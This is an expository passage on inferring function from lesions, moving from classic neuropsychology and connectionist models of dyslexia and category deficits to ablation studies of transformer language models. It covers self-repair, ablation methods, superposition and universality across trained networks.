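Researchers cannot check a proposed functional lesion by inspecting a patient's mind directly. In a computer model, they can inspect every part and know which ones are missing, so they can check whether the conclusion they draw from the deficits is correct. They have done this with small artificial neural networks since the 1980s, and more recently with a simulated computer chip.

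An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit's activity depends on the input it receives from other units, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs.

### Farah's case against locality

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticized locality, the assumption that undamaged components keep working as before. If components constantly influence one another, damage to one may change how the others behave.

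One of Martha Farah's examples was a network that she and James McClelland built in 1991 to explain a well-known double dissociation. Some patients lose much of their knowledge of living things but still know a good deal about tools and furniture, and a few have the opposite problem. The obvious explanation is that the mind stores knowledge of each category separately.

Their network had one set of semantic units for visual features (what a thing looks like) and another for functional features (what it does or what people use it for), but no separate stores for living and non-living things. The semantic units lay between the units for names and the units for pictures. Living things had about 16 visual features and 2 functional ones on average, while non-living things had about 9 and 7. Damage to the visual units therefore impaired performance on living things more, and damage to the functional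 units impaired performance on non-living things more.

Questions about what living things do would not have exposed the mistake, because damage to the visual units also made the network worse at retrieving the functional features of living things. The semantic units excited one another, and the few functional features of a lion had relied on its many visual features to become active. A hammer has enough functional features for them to support one another. A patient who has lost only visual features should still know that a lion hunts, so the network's errors would have seemed to confirm that it had a damaged store for living things.

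David Plaut, who also worked with such networks, replied to Farah in *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption* (1994). There is a good case for the position in his title. The functional units in the damaged network had the same connections and the same rule for turning input into activity as before. They behaved differently only because they received less input. If M, the model of the normal system, includes the interactions between components, then M + L still predicts the whole deficit, and Farah's example refutes only the stronger assumption that components hardly interact. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, also questioned how her models violated locality.

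This defence preserves the formula but makes single-patient studies harder. To find the functional lesion, a researcher has to work out how each possible lesion would affect the whole system, rather than list the impaired tasks and look for the component they share. Working this out usually requires a computer model.

Another commentary, *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), objected that Farah's argument did not require researchers to accept distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units stands for each item. A network with a single unit for each word can also have strong interactions. It also said that many cognitive neuropsychologists already shared her doubts about locality. Crusio's *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption* (1997) found her case convincing but complained that she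 proposed no research strategy that could do without locality. He suggested combining genetic methods with the study of individual differences in anatomy and behaviour.

### A network that misreads words

In the reading disorder deep dyslexia, patients who make errors of meaning, such as reading *river* as "ocean", nearly always make visual errors too, such as reading *scandal* as "sandals". This association is puzzling. A theorist using a box-and-arrow diagram would normally attribute visual errors to damage near the stage that processes letters, and errors of meaning to damage at a later stage. The theorist would then have to explain why nearly every patient has both kinds of damage.

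Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice offered an answer in 1991 with a network that Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, describe in detail. It learned the meanings of 40 short words for animals, foods, body parts, and indoor and outdoor objects. It had four groups of units:

- 28 letter units, each for one letter in one position.
- 40 intermediate units, which passed activity from the letter units to the semantic units.
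- 68 semantic units, each for a feature such as "hard", "has legs" or "found on farms". A word had about 15 of these features.
- 60 clean-up units, which received activity from the semantic units and sent activity back to them.

When the researchers switched on the letter units for *cat*, activity spread through the intermediate units and produced a rough pattern of semantic features. The semantic and clean-up units then adjusted this pattern over several rounds until it matched the exact meaning of *cat*. Each known meaning acted as an attractor, a pattern towards which similar patterns move. A word's basin of attraction is the set of starting patterns that end up at its meaning.

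*Cat* and *cot* look alike but have very different meanings. Their similar letters produce fairly similar rough patterns, so training has to shape the basins to separate them. Damage to the clean-up system shifts the boundaries between the basins, and the normal rough pattern for *cat* may then fall into the basin for *cot*. This is a visual error, even though the damaged part of the network has no direct contact with the letters.

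Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, at many places in the network. They ran ten versions of each lesion and presented all 40 words each time. They counted a response only if the final pattern was close to the meaning of one word and clearly further from all the others. For *cat*, "cot" was a visual error, "dog" a semantic error and "rat" a mixed one, since it resembled *cat* in both ways. With one minor exception, every type of lesion produced all three kinds of error more often than random choices from the 40 words would have. Damage near the letters caused relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meanings caused relatively more semantic ones.

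Some mixed errors would occur even if visual and semantic errors had separate causes. In this set of words, 36% of pairs shared a letter and 18% shared a category. A process that confused only similar spellings would therefore pick a word from the right category 18% of the time by accident. One that confused only similar meanings would pick a word with a shared letter 36% of the time. If a network made 100 purely visual and 100 purely semantic errors, the expected number of mixed errors would be:

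100 × 0.18/0.82 + 100 × 0.36/0.64 = 22 + 56 = 78

All but one type of lesion in Hinton and Shallice's network produced more mixed errors than this calculation predicts. When Plaut and Shallice trained other networks on noisier input, they found this excess only where the intermediate units helped to form the attractors. Nearly all the networks they tried made both visual and semantic errors, so researchers could not use the presence of both to choose between architectures, but the rate of mixed errors could help them do so.

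These results support both sides of the dispute over syndromes. Patients with deep dyslexia could have the same mixture of errors but different functional lesions, as Caramazza warned. Their symptoms could also occur together for a reason that a theory of normal reading should explain, as Zurif thought. Plaut and Shallice mention three patients who made semantic errors in reading aloud but few or no visual ones, and the explanation does not easily account for them.

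When Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the semantic units in their reading network, it still read 75% of food words correctly, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. The same lesion did not spare food words in a second network, which had the same design and learned the same words but started with different random weights. A researcher who studied only the first network might have proposed a separate store for foods. The two networks met the usual standard of universality, since they had the same functional architecture, yet only one showed the dissociation.

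### Concrete and abstract words

People with deep dyslexia usually read concrete words such as *rope* better than abstract words such as *role*. CAV, a patient Warrington reported in 1981, read abstract words better. Plaut and Shallice built another network to explain both patterns. It learned 20 pairs of words that differed by one letter, such as *tart* and *tact*. A second part of the network turned meanings into speech sounds, which the researchers used to judge its responses.

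Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words 18.2 semantic features on average and abstract words 4.7. Their results depend on this choice, but they had some evidence for it. People find it easier to state facts about the things concrete words name, and Jones reported in 1985 that this ease correlated at 0.88 with how easily a word called up an image.

They damaged five sets of connections at nine levels of severity, with 50 random lesions at each level. The table gives the results for four of these combinations.

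| Connections damaged | Proportion removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Intermediate to semantic units | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| Semantic to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| Clean-up to semantic units | 70% | 12.2% | 21.6% |

The first two sets of connections form the direct pathway from letters to meaning. Damage there made the rough semantic patterns less accurate. The clean-up system could often repair the patterns for concrete words, which had enough features to engage the clean-up units strongly. It did less to repair the patterns for abstract words, so reading of those words was more impaired. Moderate damage to the clean-up system itself made little difference to the relative accuracy of concrete and abstract words. Severe damage to it removed the repairs that concrete words needed,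 while the direct pathway could still read many abstract words on its own.

Plaut and Shallice could check this explanation by looking at the undamaged network, and part of it was wrong. They had expected that, before clean-up, the patterns for abstract words would be better organized by meaning than those for concrete words, but they found the opposite. The clean-up units did behave as predicted, with concrete words driving most of them close to fully on or off and abstract words leaving many near the middle. Nobody could have made either check in patients, and researchers might have accepted the whole explanation because it fitted the deficits.

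### What "without modularity" means

Plaut (1995) examined this double dissociation more closely in *Double dissociation without modularity*. The network had no component specifically for concrete or abstract words. As McClelland and Lupyan point out in *Commentary on Thomas*, the results would nevertheless count as evidence of separate modules for the two kinds of word under standard neuropsychological reasoning.

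The network did have specialized parts, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. The direct pathway and the clean-up system did different jobs, and damage to each typically had a different effect. A researcher would be right to infer from the double dissociation that the network had two parts and that concrete and abstract words depended on them to different degrees, but wrong to name each part after the words most affected when it was damaged.

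Plaut also found a problem that better names cannot solve. As Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) describe in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, damage to the connections from the letter units mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. In both places, however, some random lesions had the opposite effect. Two simulated patients could therefore show a double dissociation even though they had the same functional lesion on a diagram of the network and differed only in which individual connections they had lost.

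Plaut took this variation as a reason for concern about single-case studies. A researcher who happened to study one of the unusual lesions would draw the wrong conclusion about what the pathway normally did, while the average over many lesions would give the right one. This is consistent with Caramazza's argument, because Plaut knew that all the lesions were in the same pathway and so met the homogeneity condition. Researchers who average patients don't know whether their patients meet it. But Plaut's results also undermine Caramazza's alternative, since even correctly identifying the damaged pathway may not predict one patient's deficit.

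Malharin and colleagues tested whether the same thing would happen in a simpler network that had no clean-up units and connected letter units directly to semantic units. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies did worse with concrete words. Damage to the connections among the semantic units disproportionately impaired concrete words, never abstract ones.

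Their results are weaker evidence of opposite deficits than Plaut's, partly because they accepted one network with each deficit as a double dissociation. With 100 copies, small differences in both directions are likely to occur by chance. They also measured errors by the distance between the correct semantic pattern and the one the network produced, which gives larger errors for words with many features. If damage switched off every feature, the distance would be √18 (about 4.2) for a concrete word with 18 features but only √5 (about 2.2) for an abstract word with 5. This could explain part of the deficit for concrete words after damage to the semantic connections.

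In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett report apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism. They attribute these to chance, as the two tails of a bell curve of performance. This explanation is less persuasive for large dissociations, such as WB's between nouns and nonwords, because the curve would have to be extremely wide to produce them.

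Relearning can also exaggerate a dissociation. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph's reading network showed only a slight surface dyslexia pattern immediately after it was damaged, but a strong one after retraining.

In *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, Plaut recalls that researchers used to have a simple idea of a functional architecture, as boxes and arrows. Such a diagram of his networks would show the groups of units and the pathways between them, but not how much each kind of word depends on each pathway, which is what the deficits follow from.

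### Comparing lesions with what units do

In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) studied individual units instead of pathways. They trained networks, worked out what each hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the outputs) responded to, and then silenced one at a time by fixing its activity at zero. They could then check whether the errors would have led a researcher to describe the missing unit correctly.

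In one task, a network had to copy a string of eight binary digits. If the first four digits were 0000 or 1111, it had to reverse the value of each of the last three. The task resembles English spelling, in which most words follow the rules and some groups of words are exceptions. Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks with 16 hidden units each. On average, a network had about four units that, when silenced individually, caused more errors on the ordinary strings than on the exceptions, and about five that caused more errors on the exceptions. Silencing any of the other units had no effect or impaired performance on both kinds of string about equally.

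In the network the researchers analysed in detail, the effects of lesions were a good guide to what each unit did. Three units responded to the exceptional strings, and the network made more errors on those strings without them. Ten units each represented a single digit of the input, and removing them generally affected performance on the ordinary strings. The researchers could not identify a role for the last three units, and silencing them caused no substantial deficit.

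The second task was to judge simple logical arguments, which used "or", "not both" or "if … then". Medler and colleagues compared two kinds of network. In the first, each hidden unit responded most strongly to one level of input and less to anything higher or lower. In the second, each hidden unit's activity rose with its input. The table covers two units from each network.

| Unit silenced | Errors on "or" | Errors on "not both" | Errors on "if … then" | What the unit responded to |
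|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, H5 | 0 | 0 | 192 | "If … then" and "not both" |
| First network, H6 | 0 | 192 | 0 | "Not both" |
| Second network, H2 | 167 | 0 | 150 | "If … then" and "or" |
| Second network, H8 | 0 | 144 | 163 | "If … then" and "not both" |

H5 and H6 show a perfect double dissociation. From the errors, a researcher would infer that H5 handled "if … then" and H6 handled "not both". The inference is right for H6 but incomplete for H5, which also responded to "not both". The other units could evidently solve the "not both" problems without H5. For the two units from the second network, the errors matched what the units responded to.

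The mistake about H5 is to treat normal performance as proof that the lost part had nothing to do with the task, and it is easy to make with patients too. Medler and colleagues scored every answer as right or wrong, so they could have missed an effect of losing H5. The loss might have weakened the network's responses to "not both" without making any of them wrong.

Medler and colleagues conclude that a network must have some functional localization, with some units in specialized roles, to produce a double dissociation. Their results support a connection between localization and double dissociation but do not prove that localization is necessary, since they studied only two tasks and a few designs. Juola and Plunkett's network also suggests that weak dissociations can arise without it. The link also varied between networks. In the first logic network, how selectively a unit responded to the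 inputs accounted for 81% of the variation in the number of errors after its loss, but in the second it accounted for only 13%, which was not statistically significant.

### Three games on one chip

In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2016) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely and that was used in early home computers and game consoles. The processor's transistors are tiny switches, and the simulation reproduced the voltage on every wire. They chose three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's "behaviours".

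In the lesion experiment, the researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. A careless researcher might conclude that a transistor necessary only for *Donkey Kong* is dedicated to that game.

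No transistor is dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that the chip's designers did not assign transistors to particular programs. Transistors form circuits for simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and every program uses these operations in its own order. Suppose a transistor matters only when an addition carries a digit into a certain column. If *Donkey Kong* does such a sum during startup and the other two games do not, only *Donkey Kong* will fail without the transistor. A fourth game might also need it, and a rewritten *Donkey Kong* might not.

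If another transistor is necessary only for *Space Invaders*, the two lesions form a double dissociation. This shows that each game needs something at the start that the other does not. But the difference is in the operations the two programs use, and one can infer very little from it about how the chip is organized. The transistors whose removal had no effect are equally hard to interpret. They may be redundant, or they may matter only in other programs or later in the same games.

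One objection is that a processor is too different from a brain to compare fairly. Losing one transistor often stops the chip entirely, whereas brains survive the loss of many neurons, and networks like Plaut and Shallice's get worse gradually as damage increases. The processor also runs whatever program it receives, so the instructions for playing *Donkey Kong* are not in its circuits. A trained network stores what it has learned in its connections, and its units can specialize in particular tasks, as H6 did in "not both". Lesions are therefore more likely to reveal specialized parts in a network or a brain than in a general-purpose processor. But H5 shows that inferring a part's role from the task that fails without it can also go wrong in a trained network.

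In the abstract that Neuroscience News reprinted in *Classic Video Game System Used to Improve Understanding of Brain*, Jonas and Kording argue that researchers should test their methods on complex systems whose workings they already know. This argument does not rely on the chip being like a brain. If a method gives a misleading answer about a known system, researchers need a reason to trust it on systems where they cannot check the answer.

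Cognitive neuropsychologists could reply that the games were a poor choice of task, because starting a game requires many operations and the three games differ in many ways. Researchers learned more from testing MP and WB on irregular words and nonwords than they would have from asking them to read a novel or a newspaper, because the two-route theory predicts that irregular words and nonwords need different procedures. A better test of the chip would use short programs that differ in a single operation, such as adding numbers with and without a carry. If removing a transistor stopped every program that needed a carry and no others, a researcher could identify its role quite accurately. But nobody could write those programs without already suspecting that the chip adds numbers and sometimes carries a digit, and the effects of the lesions on the three games would not have suggested that.

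## Which premises hold for artificial neural networks

Plaut's and Medler's networks were small enough to examine unit by unit. Researchers now damage language models with billions of weights, also to learn how the undamaged system works. Some of Caramazza's premises are much easier to satisfy in these models than in patients, and others are harder.

A language model takes in a text and gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. Most language models are transformers, which process the text in a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of simple units called an MLP, which works on each word position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. Later layers take their input from this total, and the model computes its final scores from it. Researchers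 ablate a head by replacing its output with another value while the model runs, usually to find a circuit, a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour.

### Lesions that researchers can choose and undo

A researcher studying a network can choose the damage, undo it, and then damage something else. The intact network serves as the control, so researchers don't have to guess what it could do before the damage, as they must with most patients. Anyone with the same weights and texts can repeat the experiment exactly.

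Researchers can also make control lesions. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, three heads produce much of the increase in the right name's score. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed these three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and ranked the remaining heads by how much more important they became. The ranking placed eight known backup heads near the top, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

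To test whether any equally severe lesion would have had the same result, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real lesion in depth, harm to performance and change in the model's output. Neurologists could not collect a group of 16 control patients matched in this way. After the control lesions, the ranking scored only 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing.

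### What the missing part did

Knowing which attention head is missing identifies the physical lesion, as a perfect brain scan would, but the functional lesion is still a hypothesis. If the score for "Mary" falls without a certain head, that head may have found the name earlier in the sentence, copied it to the end, or lowered the score for "John". *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the situation as almost the opposite of most research on causes, because researchers know every parameter and can read every value, but the parameters have no obvious meaning.

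Caramazza's fourth premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Researchers still have to infer L, but they can use the network's internal activity as well as its outputs.

This also means that an average over sentences can combine two mechanisms, just as an average over patients can combine two lesions. If researchers ablate one head and average over a thousand sentences, the physical lesion is the same every time, but the functional lesion may vary because the head may do different jobs in different sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found with one version of a task often failed to explain the same model's behaviour on another version, even when the versions were variants of the sentence about Mary and John.

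Averaging over sentences is legitimate if separate analyses show the same effect in each kind of sentence. Averaging over many random lesions in one pathway, as Plaut did, is legitimate if the aim is to find the typical effect of damage to that pathway. Averaging over separately trained networks also requires universality, the assumption that the networks all perform the task in the same way.

### Transparency and self-repair

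After a stroke, a patient goes on learning and the brain may reorganize. An ablated network's weights, by contrast, stay fixed unless someone retrains it. Transparency therefore holds in the strict sense that the damaged system is the original with a local change. The undamaged components may still behave differently, because their input has changed.

McGrath and colleagues showed how large this change can be by comparing two measures. The direct effect of a layer is how much its output raises the score of the model's top-scoring word, with all other outputs held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the outputs of later layers change in response. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation also removes information that later layers may use.

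In a model with 7 billion parameters, tested on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was often smaller. After one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more to the right answer, and some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading word lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Researchers now usually use the term "self-repair" for such compensation without retraining.

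Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but the score falls by only 0.2 when researchers ablate the head. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the head's contribution.

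Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's original effect, so the model did better without a head that had been helping. Perhaps 30% of self-repair came from normalization, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head's output usually makes that size smaller, so the division leaves everything that remains larger than before, even if no other head or MLP changes its output.

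Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core units accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these units in steps, with λ = 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. For most later parts of the network, the support they gave to the verdict followed a straight line:

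support = own + γλ

Here *own* is what the part contributes without the core signal, and γ is how strongly the core signal affects it. A part with *own* = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model, which counts against the verdict. When the core signal disappears, the part contributes +0.5. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would think the part had taken on a new function, although it had followed the same rule throughout.

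Of the 81 later parts that the core signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well. If this explanation is right, self-repair does not undermine transparency, because it follows from connections that already work in the intact model. Plaut defended locality against Farah in much the same way. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, which had a one-word answer, and some of the parts did not fit the pattern.

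Even if self-repair never violates transparency, it makes ablation a poor measure of importance. The effect of removing a head depends both on what that head did and on how much later components offset its removal. Further training can also change the result. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair after the loss of one head increased steadily for a time when researchers trained a model further on sentences like the one about Mary and John.

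### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

Researchers ablate an attention head by replacing its output, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text. Each can put the network into a state that never occurred in training.

Setting a unit's activity to zero may create a strong signal instead of removing one. Suppose a unit's activity is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, and later layers respond to how far it is above or below 5. Zero is 5 below that midpoint, while the normal value for a false statement is only 1 below it, so setting the unit to zero gives later layers the signal for "false" at five times its normal strength. For a true statement, this is λ = −5 on the scale of Ahmad and colleagues. A researcher who assumed the signal was gone would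 misinterpret the resulting errors.

In this case, replacing the output with its mean, 5, would remove the signal. But if a head's output is −5 for half of the texts and +5 for the other half, its mean is 0, a value the head never produces. Resampling avoids this problem by using an output the head produced on another text, but combines it with the other heads' outputs on the current text. If one head's output comes from a sentence about Susan and all the others come from the sentence about Mary, later layers receive a mixture that no single sentence would produce.

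Such states can activate what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but affect behaviour during an intervention. A researcher may then describe a mechanism that the intact network never uses. A patient who has developed a new way of reading poses a similar problem, but here the researcher's choice of replacement causes it.

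The methods also remove different things. Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every text is in English, ablating a head that registers the language leaves that information intact, and the researcher finds no deficit. This helps isolate a narrow task but can hide a head's more general role. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) therefore replaces the head's output with zeros, and treats a large effect as evidence only that the model needs the head when the alternative is complete removal.

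No single method of replacing a component's activity is always the least damaging. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing activity with zeros did significantly less damage than replacing it with averages. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeros too aggressive, because researchers then had to keep more components to preserve performance. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling gave completely different results for the same neurons. A deficit is therefore much more convincing if it appears with several replacement methods.

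### Fractionation when units share features

Researchers can remove any attention head or unit from a network and leave the rest in place. Fractionation also requires the removed parts to correspond to functional components. In the last section, unit H5 responded to two kinds of logical argument, so removing it could not have isolated the processing of either kind. Larger networks may store more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition.

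Suppose two units represent three features, A, B and C, by these levels of activity:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Removing unit 2 leaves A unaffected but makes B and C look identical. Removing unit 1 eliminates A and weakens B and C. Neither lesion removes B alone. A researcher might conclude that unit 2 stores B and C, although both also depend partly on unit 1.

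A better lesion removes a direction, which is a particular combination of activity across units. If the researcher removes the direction for B, B disappears, but A and C each keep about 87% of their strength and remain easy to tell apart. Fractionation can therefore hold for features even when it fails for units.

To use this method, researchers have to find the right directions. They often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a large list. The list depends partly on chance. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared lists that differed only in the autoencoder's random starting point, and found that 92% of the features in one list had a match in the other when the lists had 512 features, but only 55% did when they had 32,768. Neuropsychologists have a similar problem when two diagrams divide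 reading into different boxes, although their boxes don't come from a partly random procedure.

### Universality across trained networks

Researchers who study a network can draw conclusions about the intact version of that network without assuming universality. They need that assumption only to generalize to other networks, including others with the same design. Before training, software sets the weights to random values that depend on a number called the seed. Two networks with the same design but different seeds can learn from the same texts and perform equally well but end up with different weights.

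He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared the smallest circuits in six models that share GPT-2 small's architecture. They replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads with outputs from a sentence that required a different name, and counted how often the model changed its answer to match. In the original GPT-2 small, they had to replace the outputs of three heads to change the answer more than 90% of the time. In each of the other five models, which differed from one another only in random seed, two heads were enough. With a 95% threshold, some of those five needed two heads and others needed three.

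Such counts can exaggerate the differences, because a set of two heads passes the 95% test if it succeeds 95.1% of the time but fails at 94.9%. In one model, the count rose from two to three and fell again during the second half of training, though the change was barely visible in the model's accuracy. He and colleagues also found differences within one family of models, all at least 99.9% accurate at naming capital cities. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while a smaller one and a larger one each needed three.

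For a broader comparison, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 designs from scratch with different seeds, most of them 50 times. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another copy that attended to words most similarly. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. A weakness of this measure is that two heads can attend to the same words but pass on different information about them.

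The residual stream was more similar across copies than the attention heads that feed into it. Weight decay, a training technique that keeps the weights small, made the heads of deeper models more alike with almost no change in performance. Universality in networks is therefore partly a result of how engineers train them.

For an ablation study, the most worrying differences between networks are in the effects of an intervention. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) reports the same intervention on networks trained under 25 conditions, with three seeds each. In eight conditions, the usual direction of the effect differed among the three networks, so a study of only one would have given a result that did not hold for at least one of the others.

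Other studies find more agreement, but they describe the networks at a coarser level. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in small models trained from different seeds. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that two copies of a network may learn the same features along different directions, like two maps of one town drawn with north at different edges. Researchers who compare individual weights would then see disagreement, even though the features would match if they first rotated one network's directions to align with the other's.

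Comparisons between model families are similarly mixed. *Beyond Patching* (2026) found that grouping tasks by the circuitry they used gave nearly the same groups in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, although the circuitry common to all tasks was in early layers in one model and later layers in the other. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), circuits for one kind of arithmetic were 52% to 82% similar in structure across three families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that multi-step tasks used different circuits in different families of models with about a billion parameters.

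A change of layer does not by itself violate universality, since only the location differs. The differences in arithmetic and multi-step tasks are harder to reconcile with it. At present we can reasonably expect copies of one design to share features and a broad division of labour, but not that a particular head in one copy will have a counterpart that does the same job in another.

### When either of two heads is enough

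Self-repair makes normal performance after a lesion especially hard to interpret. Suppose two heads, A and B, can each supply the right name, and the model answers correctly if at least one of them does. Both heads might always supply the name, or B might be a backup that supplies it only when A fails.

| Intervention | Both always supply the name | B supplies it only if A fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | Correct | Correct |
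| Remove B | Correct | Correct |
| Remove A and B | Wrong | Wrong |
| Remove A and hold B at its usual output | Correct | Wrong |

In both networks, removing both heads causes a deficit but removing either one alone does not, so a researcher who removed only one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither has anything to do with names. The last test distinguishes the two networks by holding B at its usual output. That output is enough if B always supplies the name. But if B is a backup, it normally outputs nothing, and holding it there prevents it from compensating for the loss of the other head.

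Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly silent backup head can be identical to an irrelevant head in its activity, in how sensitive the output is to it, and in the effect of removing it alone. A score based only on these measurements of the intact model therefore can't be used to distinguish the two.

GPT-2 small falls between the two columns. When its three main heads were removed, its preference for "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of the eight backup heads, which were already somewhat active, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the backups at their usual outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

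A researcher can conclude from a null result that the model does not need that head for these inputs, given this replacement value and everything else still in place. The intact model may still use the head. The same limit applies to studies of patients. KF's normal learning was evidence against the claim that the short-term store is necessary for learning, but it could not show that healthy people do not use the store when they learn.

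The number of combinations to test grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 small has 144 single heads but 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues avoid most of these tests by starting from a known set of main heads. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed a circuit that represents whether things are alive from each of four models, then searched for a replacement with the same method. They found no compact backup in any of them. This is good evidence against a small spare circuit of the same kind, but, as the researchers acknowledge, a backup spread across many connections could still exist.

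### Whether there is one correct explanation

Glymour showed that different architectures can allow exactly the same deficits. Artificial neural networks can also have more than one plausible explanation, even though their wiring is fully known. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks and found that several explanations met the usual standards of evidence at every stage. Different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and the same circuit allowed more than one interpretation. When the researchers started from possible algorithms instead, several matched the network's internal activity perfectly, and a single algorithm could match it in several places.

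This could have been true only of very simple tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines ordinary language models, testing every subset of a group of neurons that researchers would normally report as one explanation. Smaller or alternative groups were often sufficient when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less often when it was high.

Some of the variety in circuits comes from the search itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports three searches for circuits under each of five input conditions. In the smallest model, 87% of the connections specific to one condition appeared in only one of the three searches, while 82% of those common to all five conditions appeared in every search. Averaged over the inputs, this common core gave the correct word between 72% and 107% of the probability that the full circuit gave it. Circuits that look different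 can therefore share a mechanism. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers have to test for a shared mechanism in each case.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises the possibility that a network's computation can be divided into mechanisms in many equally faithful ways, with no single correct division. This would be a more serious problem than the one Glymour described, because he assumed that a correct architecture existed and asked whether the evidence could reveal it.

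Researchers can still establish narrower claims. He and colleagues tested statements such as "some set of at most two heads is sufficient for this task", which require only one successful example. They confirmed 220 of 223 such claims in seven language models, using a procedure that limits the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%. To show that no smaller set is sufficient, they had to rule out each one, which took about 1,000 interventions for single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for pairs. The common shortcut is to test each candidate set on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set scores above the threshold. With 100 prompts, this shortcut accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

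## Lesion experiments on trained models

If a model does worse on a task after a part is removed, that part was necessary for the original performance under those conditions. If removing the part harms one task more than another, and an equally severe lesion elsewhere does not, the part is specialized to some degree. To call it a separate component, researchers also need to find the opposite pattern after a different lesion, which is called a double dissociation. Because double dissociations can arise without separate systems, they also need evidence from inside the model about what each part does.

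In a well-known 2022 vision study, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained one network both to identify faces and to classify objects, without reserving units for either task. Removing the units that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the reverse. Training alone had produced specialized units. But because the researchers chose the units by their effect on one task, the result doesn't show that the whole network divides in two.

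### Looking for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

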